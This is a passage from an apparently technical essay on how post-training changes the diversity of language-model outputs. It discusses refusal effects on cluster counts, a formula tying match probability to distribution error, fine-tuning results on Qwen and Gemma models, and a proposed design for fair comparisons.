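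The summaries also got worse without reasoning. The share that a language model judge preferred to reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5% for Reddit and from 98% to 50% for news. Some of the recovered variety may therefore consist of poor summaries. Even so, the measure changed a lot while the model's weights stayed the same, so the format is too important for researchers to ignore.

Refusals can lower or raise the cluster count. If an assistant refuses a fifth of the prompts every time and in the same words, those prompts alone add 20 percentage points to its single-cluster rate. If it gives varied reasons for refusing, strict entailment may produce many clusters instead. Commercial services can add a filter outside the model, and Liu cites audits in which such filters produced the same refusal every time. A count from one of these services measures the whole system, so it can't show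 what post-training did to the model.

Kong and colleagues tested two community versions of models with weaker safety training and found that the models' conversations were not reliably more diverse. This is some evidence against safety training as the main cause of the repetition they studied, but the conversations had no set topic, so they probably led to few refusals anyway. For ordinary prompts, researchers should report the refusal rate separately and count clusters both with and without refusals.

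### When the starting model is too varied

A fall in diversity can bring a model closer to the people it should resemble. Suppose 70% of people answer "yes" to a survey question and 30% answer "no". A model that gives each answer half of the time is more varied than the population. If training moves it to 70% "yes" and 30% "no", its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.61 nats, but its distribution of answers now matches the population's.

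Skobelev and colleagues express this with a formula. Let *p* be the target distribution, *q* the model's distribution and *b* = *q* − *p* the model's error. If *C* is the probability that two independent answers match, then

*C*(*q*) = *C*(*p*) + Σᵢ *b*ᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

The second term is never negative, so it can only increase repetition. The third is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers. In the survey example, the second term is 0.08 and the third is −0.16, so the probability of a match falls from 0.58 to 0.50.

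They also prove that the two match probabilities differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model. This divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the target's answers than the target distribution itself would. If it is 0.01 nats, the match probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Training that makes the divergence small enough must therefore also bring the model's diversity close to the target's, whether it started too high or too low.

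In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues reported both cases on programming problems. They compared the structure of each model's 32 programs per problem with that of accepted human solutions. Two Qwen models started out with more varied programs than people wrote, and two Gemma models with less varied ones. After fine-tuning on human solutions, all four moved closer to the human level, which meant the Qwen models lost diversity.

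Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes, because their programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs were all accepted solutions. The study also used small post-trained models and supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that preference optimization corrects excess variety in base models.

Training on human data can also reduce diversity before restoring it. One of the Qwen models started close to the human level on survey questions. After a small amount of fine-tuning, two of its answers to a US survey were typically 2.22 times as likely to match as two people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the ratio stayed within 10% of the human level. A researcher who compared only two versions of the model could therefore find either a collapse or an increase in diversity, depending on which two they chose.

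### A minimal design for a fair comparison

The following design would separate most of these explanations for prompts that ask for one short answer.

1. **Models and people.** Compare a base model with its SFT and final versions on about 200 prompts that have many good answers. Collect ten answers to each prompt from different people as a reference.
2. **Format.** Give all the models the same plain prompt with the same examples. Then test the post-trained models again with their own chat template.
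3. **Sampling.** Draw 20 complete answers per prompt at temperature 1 without nucleus sampling. Repeat the test at the settings that users normally get.
4. **Quality.** Have people who don't know the source of an answer label it as acceptable, wrong, incoherent or a refusal.
5. **Counting.** Use the prompts for which every model and the group of people have at least five acceptable answers. Cluster random sets of five from each source and average the counts. Report the counts for all answers as well.

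If half of a base model's answers to a prompt are acceptable, 20 draws will contain at least five acceptable ones 99% of the time. If only a fifth are acceptable, the probability falls to 37%. The results would therefore mostly describe prompts the base model can already handle, so researchers should report how many prompts they had to leave out.

If the cluster count falls for all answers but not when researchers compare equal numbers of acceptable ones, better quality is the likely explanation. If it falls only with the chat template, the format is the likely explanation. For prompts that allow longer answers, researchers would also need to count the points within each answer and across the whole set, to test whether single answers now combine points that used to appear in separate ones.

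A fall that remains under all these conditions is good evidence that post-training narrowed the model. Researchers can then compare how often two acceptable answers match for the model and for people, to decide whether the model has collapsed relative to people. If two answers match 10% of the time for the base model, 20% for the assistant and 20% for people, post-training has halved the effective number of answers and brought it to the human level.
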